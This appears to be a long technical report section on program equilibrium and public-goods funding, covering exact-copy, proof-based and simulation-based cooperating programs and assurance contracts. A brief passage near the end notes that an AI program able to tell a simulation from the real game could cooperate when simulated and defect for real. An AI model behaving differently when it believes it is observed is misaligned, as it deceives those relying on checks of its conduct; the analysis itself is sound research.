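In the two-agent example from the last section, the Lindahl allocation charges agent 1 for 2 units of the good and agent 2 for 3. Whether an agent pays depends on how the other responds to a refusal.

| | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pay their Lindahl shares | 4.219 | 5.828 |
| It refuses, and the other buys the amount it wants | 5.197 | 6.079 |
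| It refuses, and the other gives nothing | 2.386 | 4.296 |

Tennenholtz's theorem assumes a finite number of actions, so suppose the agents give in whole cents. Both Lindahl payoffs are above the stand-alone payoffs in the bottom row, so the Lindahl allocation is a program equilibrium. Both agents could submit the same program, which gives the Lindahl share if the two programs match and nothing if they don't.

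This threat is harsher than it needs to be, and it is dangerous if something goes wrong. If the two programs fail to match because of a typing error, neither gives anything and the agents have none of the good, which in this example is infinitely bad. A milder threat also works. Suppose that agent 2 gives g units after a refusal, where g is at most 2. Agent 1 does best by topping the good up to the 2 units it would buy alone, which leaves it with

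3 − (2 − g) + 2 ln 2 = 2.386 + g.

If agent 1 refuses, it still gets its Lindahl payoff of 4.219 when agent 2 gives 2 ln 2.5, or about 1.83 units. Agent 1 therefore gains nothing by refusing as long as agent 2's program responds to a refusal by giving no more than that, instead of the 3 units agent 2 would otherwise buy.

Agent 2 loses very little by carrying out the threat. If agent 1 tops the good up to 2 units, agent 2 gets 4 − 1.83 + 3 ln 2, or 4.247, which is about 0.05 less than the 4.296 it would have got by giving in and buying 3 units itself. If agent 1 adds nothing, agent 2's loss rises to about 0.31, but agent 1 would then get 4.212, slightly less than it gets by joining.

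Agent 1 can deter agent 2 in the same way by giving at most 1.53 units instead of 2. Agent 2 would then top the good up to 3 units and end up with 5.828, the same as it gets by joining. Agent 1 would get 3.665, compared with 2.386 if it paid for 2 units alone.

In the 100-agent game, only 19 of the other 99 agents need to withhold their gifts to remove the gain from refusing. If the remaining 80 still give, the refuser gets 1 plus 80 × 0.05, or 5, which is what it would get by joining.

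### Which assumption fails

None of this contradicts Saijo and Yamato's theorem, because the programs break a condition that the theorem requires for two agents. Under this condition, called the Robinson Crusoe condition, a sole participant gets the outcome that is best for it. Here, an agent counts as joining if it submits the common text and as staying out if it submits anything else or nothing. If agent 1 stays out, agent 2's program gives at most 1.83 units, although agent 2 would be better off giving 3.

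The proof for this example therefore no longer applies. If the programs give nothing after a refusal, the agents' payoffs from staying out add up to 6.682 instead of 11.276. Together the agents can reach 10.047, so they can easily find a division of the cost that both prefer to staying out.

For larger groups, the theorem instead requires contribution monotonicity, which means that the earlier participants do not pay more when another agent joins. In the 100-agent game with exact-copy programs, the first 99 participants pay nothing if the last agent stays out and one unit each if it joins. By joining and paying one unit, the last agent therefore adds 100 units to the fund, whereas the proof of Theorem 9 allows for at most one.

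Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Wireless Power Transfer with Information Asymmetry*, describe a setting where a single supplier can cancel the project if anyone stays out, as Saijo and Yamato imagined. A transmitter broadcasts power that any nearby device can harvest, and the devices have no other power source. Each device first signals whether it will join a payment scheme. If any device declines, the transmitter sends no power to anyone. Zhang and colleagues prove that no device is worse off by joining.

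Unlike a designer with a monopoly on the good, each agent in a program game can cancel only its own contribution, and an agent that refuses to join can still buy the good for itself. Saijo and Yamato thought a designer would need the power to cancel the good, but agents can get enough of that power by committing to withhold their contributions if another agent refuses. An agent then compares joining with what it would get by buying the good alone, or with something better if the threat is mild. The resulting requirement is stricter than individual rationality but weaker than the voluntary participation condition.

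Each agent binds only itself, so the agents do not have to surrender their money to a central mechanism, unlike the participants in Samejima's redesigned one.

### What the programs must do

The escape from the theorem depends on several assumptions of its own.

- **The agents choose their programs simultaneously.** Unlike the participants in Saijo and Yamato's model, they must fix their responses before they know who has stayed out. If agent 1 could first submit a program that never gives anything, agent 2 would do best to answer with one that gives 3 units, and agent 1 would again get 5.197.
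- **The programs are readable.** An exact-copy program needs the full text of every other program. A summary of what another program does, or its owner's assurance, is not enough.
- **The programs are binding.** After a refusal, agent 2 would like to replace its program with one that gives 3 units. If agent 1 expects this, the threat fails. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs need not be what carries out the actions they select, so something must also ensure that the agents really pay.
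- **The programs cover all of an agent's giving.** Suppose that agent 2's program controls only the money it pays into the scheme. After a refusal the program gives 1.83 units, but agent 2 can then buy another 1.17 units outside the scheme, and agent 1 enjoys all 3.
- **The agents know who the others are.** The transmitter in Zhang and colleagues' scheme has to know how many devices there are, because otherwise it cannot tell whether one has stayed silent. Programs likewise cannot respond to the refusal of a beneficiary that nobody knows about.

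The third and fourth assumptions are particularly demanding. Even if an agent's program is published, its owner may have other bank accounts or a second agent outside the scheme. Agent 1 would need to know that none of these will supply the missing 1.17 units. It cannot learn this by reading agent 2's program unless that program, or whatever enforces it, also controls those sources of money.

The example also assumes that the agents know each other's payoffs. The limit of 1.83 units depends on agent 1's taste parameter. If agent 2 overestimates how much agent 1 gains from the scheme, it may set a threat that is too weak.

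### Too many equilibria

The main objection to the folk theorem is that it permits too many outcomes. Programs make full funding an equilibrium, but they do not remove the equilibria that existed without them. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that every pure-strategy Nash equilibrium of the original game is also an outcome of a program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that ignores the others and always takes that player's equilibrium action. No player can change what the other programs do, so no player gains by deviating, just as in the original game. Everyone giving nothing is therefore still an equilibrium in the 100-agent game.

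This equilibrium is easier to leave than the original one. An agent that switches from always keeping its unit to the exact-copy program loses nothing when the others always keep theirs, because the new program gives only if all 99 others match it. But the agent gains nothing until every other agent switches too.

Unequal outcomes are a harder problem. In the two-agent example, every affordable way to split the cost of 5 units is a program equilibrium. So are the two outcomes in which one agent pays for everything it wants and the other gives nothing.

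| Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 pays | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5.219 | 4.828 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.219 | 5.828 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.219 | 6.828 |
| 0 | 3 | 5.197 | 4.296 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.386 | 6.079 |

The first three rows are all efficient, but agent 1 prefers the first and agent 2 the third. Suppose each submits the text for its favourite, with the mildest threat that supports it. The texts don't match, so both programs carry out their threats. Agent 1 gives 0.53 units and agent 2 gives 0.83. Their payoffs are 3.090 and 4.101, so each does worse than under any of the three efficient divisions.

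The same dispute can arise in the 100-agent game. A text might require 99 agents to give and exempt the hundredth, which would get 5.95 while the others got 4.95. This is an equilibrium because 4.95 is more than the 1 each agent gets when nobody gives. Any group of 20 or more agents could be the only givers, although a group of exactly 20 would just break even. Each owner would prefer the text that exempts its own agent, but if all 100 submit such texts, no two match and nobody gives. Each agent therefore has a reason to hold out for its preferred text before the agents settle on one, even though none can gain by free-riding afterward.

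Other ways of handling conditional promises can make the problem worse. Bastianello and Ismail assume that every player gets the game's worst payoff if their promises conflict or leave the outcome unclear. With two players, the equilibria resemble Tennenholtz's, since each player must get at least what it can guarantee itself. With four or more players, every outcome of the original game can be an equilibrium, because the promises can be written so that any single deviation leads to a conflict. This would include one agent giving its unit and getting back 0.05 while the other 99 keep theirs. Bastianello and Ismail respond with a stricter kind of equilibrium that must also withstand deviations by groups.

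Even agents that want the same division may fail to achieve it if their programs differ trivially. Howard observed that adding a few spaces to a self-recognising program creates a new type that cooperates with its own copies but not with the original. In the 100-agent game, one stray space in one program's text would reduce everyone's payoff from 5 to 1 if the programs used the harshest threat. Cooper and colleagues expect the same failure between communities that write their programs independently. Later researchers have therefore looked for programs that respond to what another program does, by proving facts about it or simulating it, rather than to its exact text.

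## Programs that can cooperate in groups without being identical

Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are even more likely to fail in larger groups. If each of 100 owners independently has a 99% chance of submitting the agreed text without an error, all 100 texts match only about 37% of the time. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that such programs also defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python.

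### Proving that the other program will cooperate

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) introduced programs that use formal logic to reason about each other. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes a simple version for two players. The program searches for a proof of the statement "if this program cooperates, the other program will cooperate", and cooperates if it finds one. When it faces its own copy, both halves of the statement mean the same thing, so the proof is trivial. If the copy has different spacing or a few reordered lines, the proof is only slightly longer.

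A stricter program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Critch called it FairBot and later, with colleagues, DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Two of these programs cooperate with each other, even though they seem bound to get stuck because each needs a proof about the other first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them at first gave the wrong answer.

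The explanation is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. A sound system, which proves only true statements, therefore cannot prove this conditional when P is false. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. When P is a contradiction, the conditional is equivalent to the system's consistency, so a system that could prove its own consistency could also prove a contradiction.

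Let P be the statement that both programs will cooperate. If P has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The formal system can prove this implication from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem P has a proof, and both programs find it and cooperate.

Critch and colleagues summarise how the theorem's proof avoids an endless regress. The proof starts with a sentence that means, in effect, "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate." If the agents could verify it, they could also verify that they will cooperate, and so they would cooperate. This is what the sentence asserts, so it is true. This argument verifies the sentence, so the agents cooperate.

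A defector cannot exploit such a program. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, it contains no proof that a defector will cooperate.

### Searches that have to stop

Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, but a real program must stop searching for one at some point. Critch therefore proved a version for programs that consider only proofs of up to k characters. Let p(k) be a statement about programs with this limit, such as "both will cooperate". Suppose the formal system can prove that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof within the limit, then p(k) is true. Then it can also prove p(k) for every k above some threshold.

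Two programs with large enough limits therefore cooperate, even if their limits and code differ. Critch's result covers any two programs that each cooperate whenever they find a short enough proof that the other will. The method fails when the limits are very low. Critch and colleagues observe that a program limited to proofs of 10 characters cannot even prove that a program that always defects will defect.

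The outcome also depends on which statement a program tries to prove. Critch and colleagues prove that two CUPODs ("cooperate unless proof of defection") with high limits defect against each other, even though CUPOD looks more generous than DUPOC because it cooperates by default. A proof that they will defect would make them defect, so such a proof exists, by the same reasoning that shows two DUPOCs cooperate.

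Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated, and Duclaux and colleagues proved this for a particular formal system. Swapping the labels "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns DUPOC into CUPOD and turns every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must act in opposite ways. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, it must defect while CUPOD cooperates.

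Predicting such programs by intuition is risky even for specialists. Critch and colleagues considered a program that defects if it can prove "if this program cooperates, the other will defect". As an easy exercise, they asked what happens when it meets a program that always cooperates, and answered that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues used Löb's theorem to show that the first program defects. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. A proof that the program will defect would therefore also prove the statement it is looking for and make it defect, which is another self-fulfilling prophecy.

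### Payor's lemma

A result by James Payor gives a shorter route to cooperation and extends easily to groups. Write □x for "x is provable". Payor's lemma then states:

If □(□x → x) → x is provable, then x is provable.

Let x be the statement that everyone in a group will give. The inner part, □x → x, then means that the group will give if it can prove that it will, which is a kind of trustworthiness. By the lemma, a group gives if it provably gives whenever it can prove that it is trustworthy in this sense.

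Kumar (2023) sets out the proof in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*. It needs only two rules about provability. The first is that after proving a statement, one may conclude that it is provable. The second is that after proving "a implies b", one may conclude that if a is provable, so is b.

| Step | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | If x is true, then "□x implies x" is true as well |
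| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Step 1 and the second rule |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | The lemma's assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | Steps 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | Step 4 and the first rule |
| 6 | x | Steps 3 and 5 |

This proof of Löb's theorem is about a third as long as the usual one and does not need a sentence that refers to itself.

In the 100-agent game, let E be the statement that all 100 agents give. Suppose each program gives its agent's unit if it can prove □E → E. Then if □E → E is provable, everyone gives, which is the assumption of Payor's lemma with E in place of x. So E is provable, all 100 agents give, and each gets 5. The programs can be written in different languages and can even use different proof systems, as long as each system extends Peano arithmetic.

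Free-riding does not benefit an owner either, provided the programs give only when they find the proof. If one owner submits a program that always keeps its unit, E is false and a sound system cannot prove it. The other programs also cannot prove □E → E, because by Löb's theorem E would then be provable. The other 99 programs therefore keep their units, and the owner who submitted the free-riding program gets 1 instead of 5.

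### One unreadable member

By the same argument, cooperation fails when the group includes a program about which nobody can prove anything. Suppose the hundredth agent is a large neural network that would in fact give. The others cannot prove that it will, so they cannot prove E, and all 99 keep their units. The network gives alone and ends up with 0.05, while each of the others has 1.05.

A DUPOC does not reward a program made of "spaghetti code", even if that program would cooperate. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it rewards programmers for writing code that others can analyse. But Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, which could rule out many AI agents. Oesterheld similarly questions which programs one can prove things about. Oesterheld and Filan treat the proofs partly as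 a metaphor for agents that have good beliefs about each other.

Short programs can be hard to verify too. Duclaux and colleagues describe one that searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It always cooperates against DUPOC, but only because its search fails. DUPOC therefore has to prove, within its own limit, that a search of the same size will fail. Such a proof may be longer than any the search covers. Whether it fits within DUPOC's limit depends on an open problem about proof length, so nobody knows whether DUPOC will cooperate with this program.

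Replacing proof with a high probability would be one way to relax the requirement. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, Abram Demski, a researcher on logical uncertainty, conjectured that a version of the lemma would hold in many systems where beliefs can refer to themselves. He called the supporting theorem "only very limited evidence". Kumar then proposed a proof in which each agent has its own threshold, such as 90%, and the group cooperates when its confidence exceeds the highest threshold.

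Kumar later added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused" and asking readers not to take it literally, but still stood by some of its core intuitions. Demski had objected that Kumar treats probability 1 as equivalent to provability. In the logic Kumar uses, the sentence "this sentence has a probability below 1" must receive probability 1, but it is neither true nor provable. So no established theorem here covers groups that rely on confidence instead of proof.

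### Running the other program

A program can also find out what another program will do by running it, but as Howard noted, two programs that run each other may never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response.

When two such programs meet, each simulation in the chain has a probability ε of being the last. The chain therefore always ends, after an average of (1 − ε)/ε simulations, or 19 if ε is 0.05. The last program cooperates and each earlier program copies the one it simulated, so both players are certain to cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

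In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Oesterheld uses in the interview, each player can take 1 for itself or give 3 to the other. A player whose program always takes the 1 loses the other's gift with probability 1 − ε. Defecting gains 1 but loses 3(1 − ε) on average, so it leaves the player worse off as long as ε is below two thirds.

The program runs into trouble when there are more players. The obvious extension is to simulate all n − 1 other programs with probability 1 − ε. Each program then starts an average of

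(n − 1)(1 − ε)

new simulations. Cooper and colleagues show that if this number exceeds 1, the simulations may multiply forever. With three players and ε = 0.1, the process has only a one in nine chance of ever finishing. Even at exactly 1, the expected running time is infinite.

For 100 agents, staying at or below 1 requires ε to be at least 98/99. Each program would then give without checking the others about 99% of the time, leaving almost no threat to deter free-riding. If ε is 98/99, an agent that keeps its unit gains 0.95. Each of the other 99 programs withholds its gift with a probability of only 1/99, so the agent loses an average of 0.05 from withheld gifts and is again better off free-riding.

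In some games a single simulation is enough. Cooper and colleagues consider a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each program picks one other player at random, simulates it and copies its action. This is an equilibrium if ε is at most one third. The method also works in the 100-agent game. Suppose one agent always keeps its unit, and let p be the probability that any other given agent does so too. A program that runs a simulation picks the refuser 1 time in 99 and another copier 98 times in 99, so

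p = (1 − ε)(1/99 + 98p/99), which gives p = (1 − ε)/(1 + 98ε).

A program that refuses to contribute gains 0.95, but it also causes each of the others to keep its unit with probability p, which reduces the refuser's payoff by 4.95p on average. Refusing therefore leaves it worse off if ε is below about 0.04. If ε is 0.01, p is 0.5, and the refuser's average payoff is 3.475 instead of 5.

This works because the programs respond to any refusal by keeping their own units, which hurts everyone, so they don't need to find out who refused first. Cooper and colleagues give a different three-player game where one player can punish only by taking money from one of the others and giving it to the third. If the punishing player simulates another player and sees a defection, it cannot tell whether that player defected first or was reacting to someone else, so simulating one player at random does not solve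 this game.

### A shared source of randomness

Cooper and colleagues' solution is to make all the simulations stop at the same depth. Every program receives the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. The program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and this count, T, is its position in an imaginary repeated game.

- If T is 0, the program acts immediately, as a player would in the first round.
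- If T is larger, it simulates every program, including itself, in each earlier round. It does this by removing numbers from the start of the sequence before passing it on, which gives the simulated programs a smaller T.
- It then responds to the history of actions it has observed. For example, it might give unless somebody has already refused.

T falls at every level, so the simulations must end. A simulated program cannot detect that it is being simulated, just as a player in a repeated game cannot tell which round will be the last.

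The number of simulations still grows very quickly if each program repeats work that others have done. With 100 agents and T = 10, it exceeds 10²⁰. Most of these are duplicates, so a program that stores its results needs only 100 simulations per round, or 1,000 in all.

Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs. Any payoffs the players can reach together, including by coordinating on random events, are possible in equilibrium if every player gets strictly more than its guaranteed minimum. The payoff of 5 each in the 100-agent game qualifies, because the guaranteed minimum is 1. The programs can thus support almost all the payoffs that exact-copy programs can, in groups of any size.

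Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs could produce the shared numbers by combining random numbers supplied by each owner. No owner could then influence the result as long as the others chose theirs at random. One weakness is that a number of finite length can produce only a finite sequence, so there is a last possible round. A program that detected it was in that round could infer that no other program was simulating it and safely defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that long numbers would make this impractical to exploit, and leave the details for later work.

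### Without shared randomness

If each program has only its own random numbers, different programs end up in different rounds, so some detect a refusal that others miss. Cooper and colleagues prove that their folk theorem still holds, except for the coordinated random outcomes, when payoffs are additively separable, meaning that each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on only one player's action.

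The 100-agent game has this form. An agent's payoff is

(1 if it keeps its unit, or 0.05 if it gives) + 0.05 for each other agent that gives.

Each gift is worth the same amount, so an agent's loss from refusing to give depends only on how often each of the other agents withholds its gift, and not on whether they do so on the same occasions. If one agent always keeps its unit, every program with a T of at least 1 will detect this. Each of the other agents then withholds its gift with probability 1 − ε, which reduces the refuser's expected payoff by 4.95(1 − ε). Refusing leaves an agent worse off if ε is below about 0.81, compared with 0.04 when each program simulates one other agent.

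The theorem does not cover many public goods, because the value of one agent's gift can depend on how much others have given. This happens in the two-agent example of earlier sections, where payoffs depend on the logarithm of the total, and in a project that goes ahead only if contributions reach its full cost. Such goods may still have simulation-based equilibria, but this theorem doesn't guarantee them.

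For some games, no simulation-based program can sustain cooperation without shared randomness. Cooper and colleagues show this with an example in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. The others can limit the defector to 9, but only if both hire a lawyer, since one lawyer has no effect on a defector.

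Programs with independent random numbers cannot coordinate this response reliably enough. If the first pirate's program defects from the latest round it has at least a three-quarters chance of reaching, it still averages at least 10.5 when the others respond by defecting. Lawyers can deter this only if the second pirate's program has at least a three-quarters chance of being in a later round, where it can see the defection. But then the second pirate could defect from that later round on. To deter this, the first pirate's program would need at least a three-quarters chance of reaching a round later still, which is impossible because its starting round was the latest with that chance. So full cooperation is not an equilibrium for these programs, although exact-copy programs or shared random numbers could support it.

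Cooper and colleagues do not know exactly which outcomes remain possible. Funding schemes may face a similar difficulty if one agent withholding payment has no effect and several must do so at once to deter another from refusing to pay.

### What each kind of program needs

| | Exact-copy | Proof-based | Simulation-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| What others must be able to do with the code | Compare it character by character | Prove how it will act | Run it on inputs of their choice |
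| Main computing cost | Comparing texts | Searching for proofs | Running the other programs, often many times |
| Response to an unfamiliar program that would cooperate | Defects | Cooperates if it finds a proof | Cooperates if the simulations finish and show cooperation |
| Main obstacle in groups | Any difference in the text | One member about whom nothing can be proved | Simulations that multiply, or responses that must coincide |

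Simulation is the most promising of the three for neural networks, since running a network does not require understanding it. But a program that can tell a simulation from the real game could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. Simulating AI agents could also take a lot of computation. If ε is 0.5 in the 100-agent game, a program that simulates everyone looks back one round on average, which takes about 100 simulations if it stores its results. An agent that always refuses then averages 3.475. Simulating one random agent at a time with ε = 0.01 deters refusal equally well and takes 99 simulations on average.

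The time a program takes to find a proof depends heavily on how it searches. If it tries every string of characters in alphabetical order, the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that programmers can put a known proof at the top of the list, and that two DUPOCs would then finish in a fraction of a second. This helps only when programmers can anticipate what kind of program theirs will meet. Duclaux and colleagues considered it impractical to run their programs' full searches, so they worked out the results mathematically and used a computer to check the proofs.

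Members of a group may not all need to use the same method. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines whether proof-based and simulation-based programs can cooperate with each other, and Löb's theorem suggests why they can. Suppose a DUPOC meets Oesterheld's simulating program. DUPOC cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, and the simulating program runs DUPOC and cooperates if DUPOC does. A proof that the simulating program cooperates would therefore make that statement true, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem, DUPOC finds such a proof if its limit is high enough.

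Programs with different code must still demand the same contributions to cooperate. In the two-agent example, suppose agent 1's program pays for 1 unit if it can prove that agent 2 will pay for 4, while agent 2's program pays for 2 units if it can prove that agent 1 will pay for 3. Neither proof exists, so both programs carry out their threats, as programs that require identical code do when their texts don't match.

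## Contribution rules that survive a few refusals

Programs that can read each other still need a rule for handling refusals to give. Under a unanimity rule, either everyone gives or nobody does. This makes every agent pivotal, but a single crash, typing error or unreadable program ends the funding. A rule that tolerates some refusals would avoid this, but an agent that expects the others to give anyway has a reason to refuse.

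### All or nothing

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) describes a town that must build a dike 6 feet high to hold back a flood. A townsman who works on the dike alone wastes his effort and gets a payoff of −100. If everyone helps, each gets 900, but someone who stays at home while the others build gets 950. Each townsman therefore has two reasons not to help, because the others may not turn up, and if they do, they may not need him.

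An assurance contract, under which signatories pay only if enough others sign, removes the risk of wasted effort. But unless the contract requires every signature, the townsman still prefers the 950 he gets by refusing to the 900 he gets by signing. If it does require every signature, he gets 900 by signing and 0 by refusing.

A rule that requires everyone to sign has many equilibria in which the project fails. If two or more people refuse, none of them can rescue the project by signing alone, so none has a reason to change. With 25 people there are more than 33 million equilibria, and the dike gets built in only one. If signing takes even a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, anyone who expects someone else to refuse will refuse too. Transparent programs help because each can check what the others will do before it commits anything.

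Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, tested whether a lower threshold works better with people. They put 196 students into groups of four for ten rounds. The payoffs had the same form as in the 100-agent game, but each student had 20 units, and each unit given returned 0.4 to each group member. Before each round, students could join an institution that would make its members give all 20 units if enough students joined.

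| Rule | Rounds in which the institution formed | Average gift out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All four must join | 57% | 13.6 |
| At least three must join | 44% | 9.3 |
| All four, with a second attempt at three | 53% | 12.4 |

The differences in how often the institution formed were not statistically significant, but the lower threshold reduced giving. Students were less willing to join when the group did not need them, and even less willing after a round in which only three of the four members had paid.

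This favours unanimity only in small groups. If the students' decisions had been independent, a success rate of 57% would mean that each joined about 87% of the time. At that rate, all members of a group of a hundred would join less than once in a million attempts.

### What happens at a 90% threshold

Forethought models a contract for larger groups. Each of N people decides whether to sign without knowing what the others will do. If at least a fraction q of them sign, each signatory pays 1 and qN goes to a good everyone shares. If too few sign, nobody pays. Any payments beyond qN are wasted, which simplifies the mathematics. Each person values a unit spent on the shared good at m times a unit spent on themselves, where m is less than 1.

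Universal signing is not an equilibrium when the threshold is 90%, because any one person could withdraw without affecting the outcome. Forethought therefore looks for an equilibrium in which everyone signs with the same probability, p. People randomise only if signing and refusing are equally good for them. If X is the number of other people who sign and k = qN is the threshold, this means that

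Pr(X = k − 1) × (mk − 1) = Pr(X ≥ k).

The left side is the gain from signing when one's signature decides whether the contract succeeds. The right side is the cost of signing when the contract would have succeeded anyway, which is 1 unit times the probability of that case.

Suppose there are 1,000 people, m is 1% and the threshold is 90%. A successful contract gives everyone a benefit of 9 for a payment of 1. The equation becomes Pr(X = 899) × 8 = Pr(X ≥ 900), where X counts signatures among the other 999 people. At the solution, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, so the contract succeeds only about 33% of the time.

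| People | Value of shared spending (m) | Benefit to each person if the contract succeeds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 4.5 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9 | 33% |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 90,000 | 99% |
| 100 million | 0.001% | 900 | 0.1% |

The top row applies the equation to the 100-agent game, where an agent's average payoff is about 3.1, compared with 5 if everyone gave. For the bottom row, Forethought reports a success rate of 0.001%, but its equation gives about 0.11%. At either rate, people almost always lose a benefit of 900 because each hopes to avoid paying 1.

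### The chance of being pivotal

The results in the table depend on how often one signature decides the outcome. The number of signatures varies around its average, with a standard deviation of about √(Nq(1 − q)). The chance that it lands on one particular number is therefore at most about

0.4 / √(Nq(1 − q)).

At a 90% threshold, the chance of being pivotal is about 13% in a group of 100 people but only 1 in 7,500 in a group of 100 million. It falls by a factor of 10 each time the group becomes 100 times larger.

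A signature is worth roughly the benefit of a successful contract, mqN, multiplied by this chance. Since N divided by √N is √N, the value of a signature grows in proportion to m√N. At a 90% threshold, the relevant number is 3m√N. It is 0.3 in the bottom row of the table, where the contract almost never succeeds, and 30 in the row above, where it almost always does. For large groups, the same approximation gives a 50% chance of success when this number is about 1.25 and a 90% chance when it is about 5. To succeed 90% of the time, a group of 100 million would need a benefit of about 15,000 per person for a payment of 1.

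For a fixed m, larger groups do better in Forethought's model because the contract provides more of the good. The result reverses when the good has a fixed size. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) studies a project that needs a fixed number of contributors, at least two, and gives every member the same benefit regardless of group size. Contributors don't get their money back if the project fails. Nöldeke and Peña take the equilibrium with the highest payoff among those in which everyone contributes with the same probability, and prove that both the payoff and the chance of success fall as the group grows.

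In one of their examples, the project needs six contributors and contributing costs a fifth of the benefit. Groups of up to 22 have some chance of success, but in larger groups nobody contributes. If the cost is low enough, the chance of success levels off above zero as the group grows. For example, it approaches about 72% when the cost is the same but the project needs only two contributors. Nöldeke and Peña find the same decline when failed projects refund contributions, again provided the cost is low enough.

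### Paying people to sign

Tabarrok proposed strengthening assurance contracts with a bonus. In a dominant assurance contract, an entrepreneur offers to build the good if at least K people sign, in which case each signatory pays a price S. If fewer than K people sign, the entrepreneur pays each signatory a bonus of F.

When K includes everyone, signing is a dominant strategy, which means it is best whatever the others do. In an example from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), the good is worth $100 to each person and the price is $80. A person who signs gains $20 if everyone else signs and receives the bonus if someone else refuses. Because the bonus gives people who expect the contract to fail a reason to sign, pessimism is no longer self-reinforcing.

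In equilibrium everyone signs, so the entrepreneur never pays the bonus, and even a tiny bonus is enough. The entrepreneur can charge almost the full value of the good, although Tabarrok expects competition to push the price down to each person's share of the cost. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) reports that refund bonuses have worked in laboratory experiments by Tabarrok, Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas. It recommends them for "some types of public goods".

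Forethought doubts that bonuses solve the main problem. A contract that requires unanimity still fails if one person makes a mistake. With a lower threshold, people free-ride because they hope the contract will succeed without them, and a bonus paid only if it fails doesn't reduce what they gain by free-riding when it succeeds.

In the 100-agent game with a threshold of 90, the contract succeeds 58% of the time without a bonus. Adding a bonus of 0.1 to Forethought's equation raises this to about 61%, and a bonus of 1, as large as the payment itself, raises it to about 75%. But a sponsor who promised a bonus of 1 might owe it to 89 people, so it would need 89 units in reserve, almost enough to pay for the good outright, to support a contract that raises 90.

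Bonuses also raise little money when the entrepreneur does not know who values the good. The 2023 essay *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* shows that if people's valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the entrepreneur's expected profit grows only with the square root of the group's size, correcting Tabarrok's claim that it grows in proportion to the size. This is because the profit comes from the chance that each signatory is pivotal, which falls from about 8% for 100 people to 4% for 400. By Tabarrok's formula, 100 people who value the good at 50 in total yield an expected profit of about 2, even if the good costs nothing to build.

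The problem disappears if everyone is known to value the good above some minimum, because the entrepreneur can charge slightly less than that minimum and require everyone to sign. In a comment on the essay, its author suggests that advanced AI might find this easier, since it could predict agents' preferences better and read open-source agents' code.

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) raise a different objection in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*. They argue that Tabarrok's result requires the good's value to jump at exactly one level of funding, as it does for a dike that is useless below 6 feet. If the value rises smoothly, even very steeply, the good may be badly underfunded under any form of contract.

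They don't explain why, but the difficulty is clear if signatories can renegotiate. Suppose 99 people have signed and a slightly lower dike would protect them almost as well. The 99 would rather build that dike than none, so the hundredth person can safely refuse. Binding programs avoid this by creating the jump in benefits themselves. In the 100-agent game, each gift adds the same value, but if 99 programs give only if all 100 do, a refuser's payoff still falls from 5 to 1.

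### Naming the contributors

A different voting rule would not make everyone pivotal in a large group whose members act partly at random. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (1996) prove in *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence* that only a limited number of players can each change the probability of the outcome by more than a given amount. This limit does not depend on the size of the group, and simple majority rule already reaches it.

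The alternative is to reduce the randomness. Forethought's contract often fails because nobody knows who else will sign, but it also has equilibria in which everybody knows who will. Tabarrok shows that when a contract needs K signatures from a larger group, exactly K people signing is an equilibrium, as long as the good is worth at least its price to each of them. Every signatory is then pivotal, and the rest of the group free-rides.

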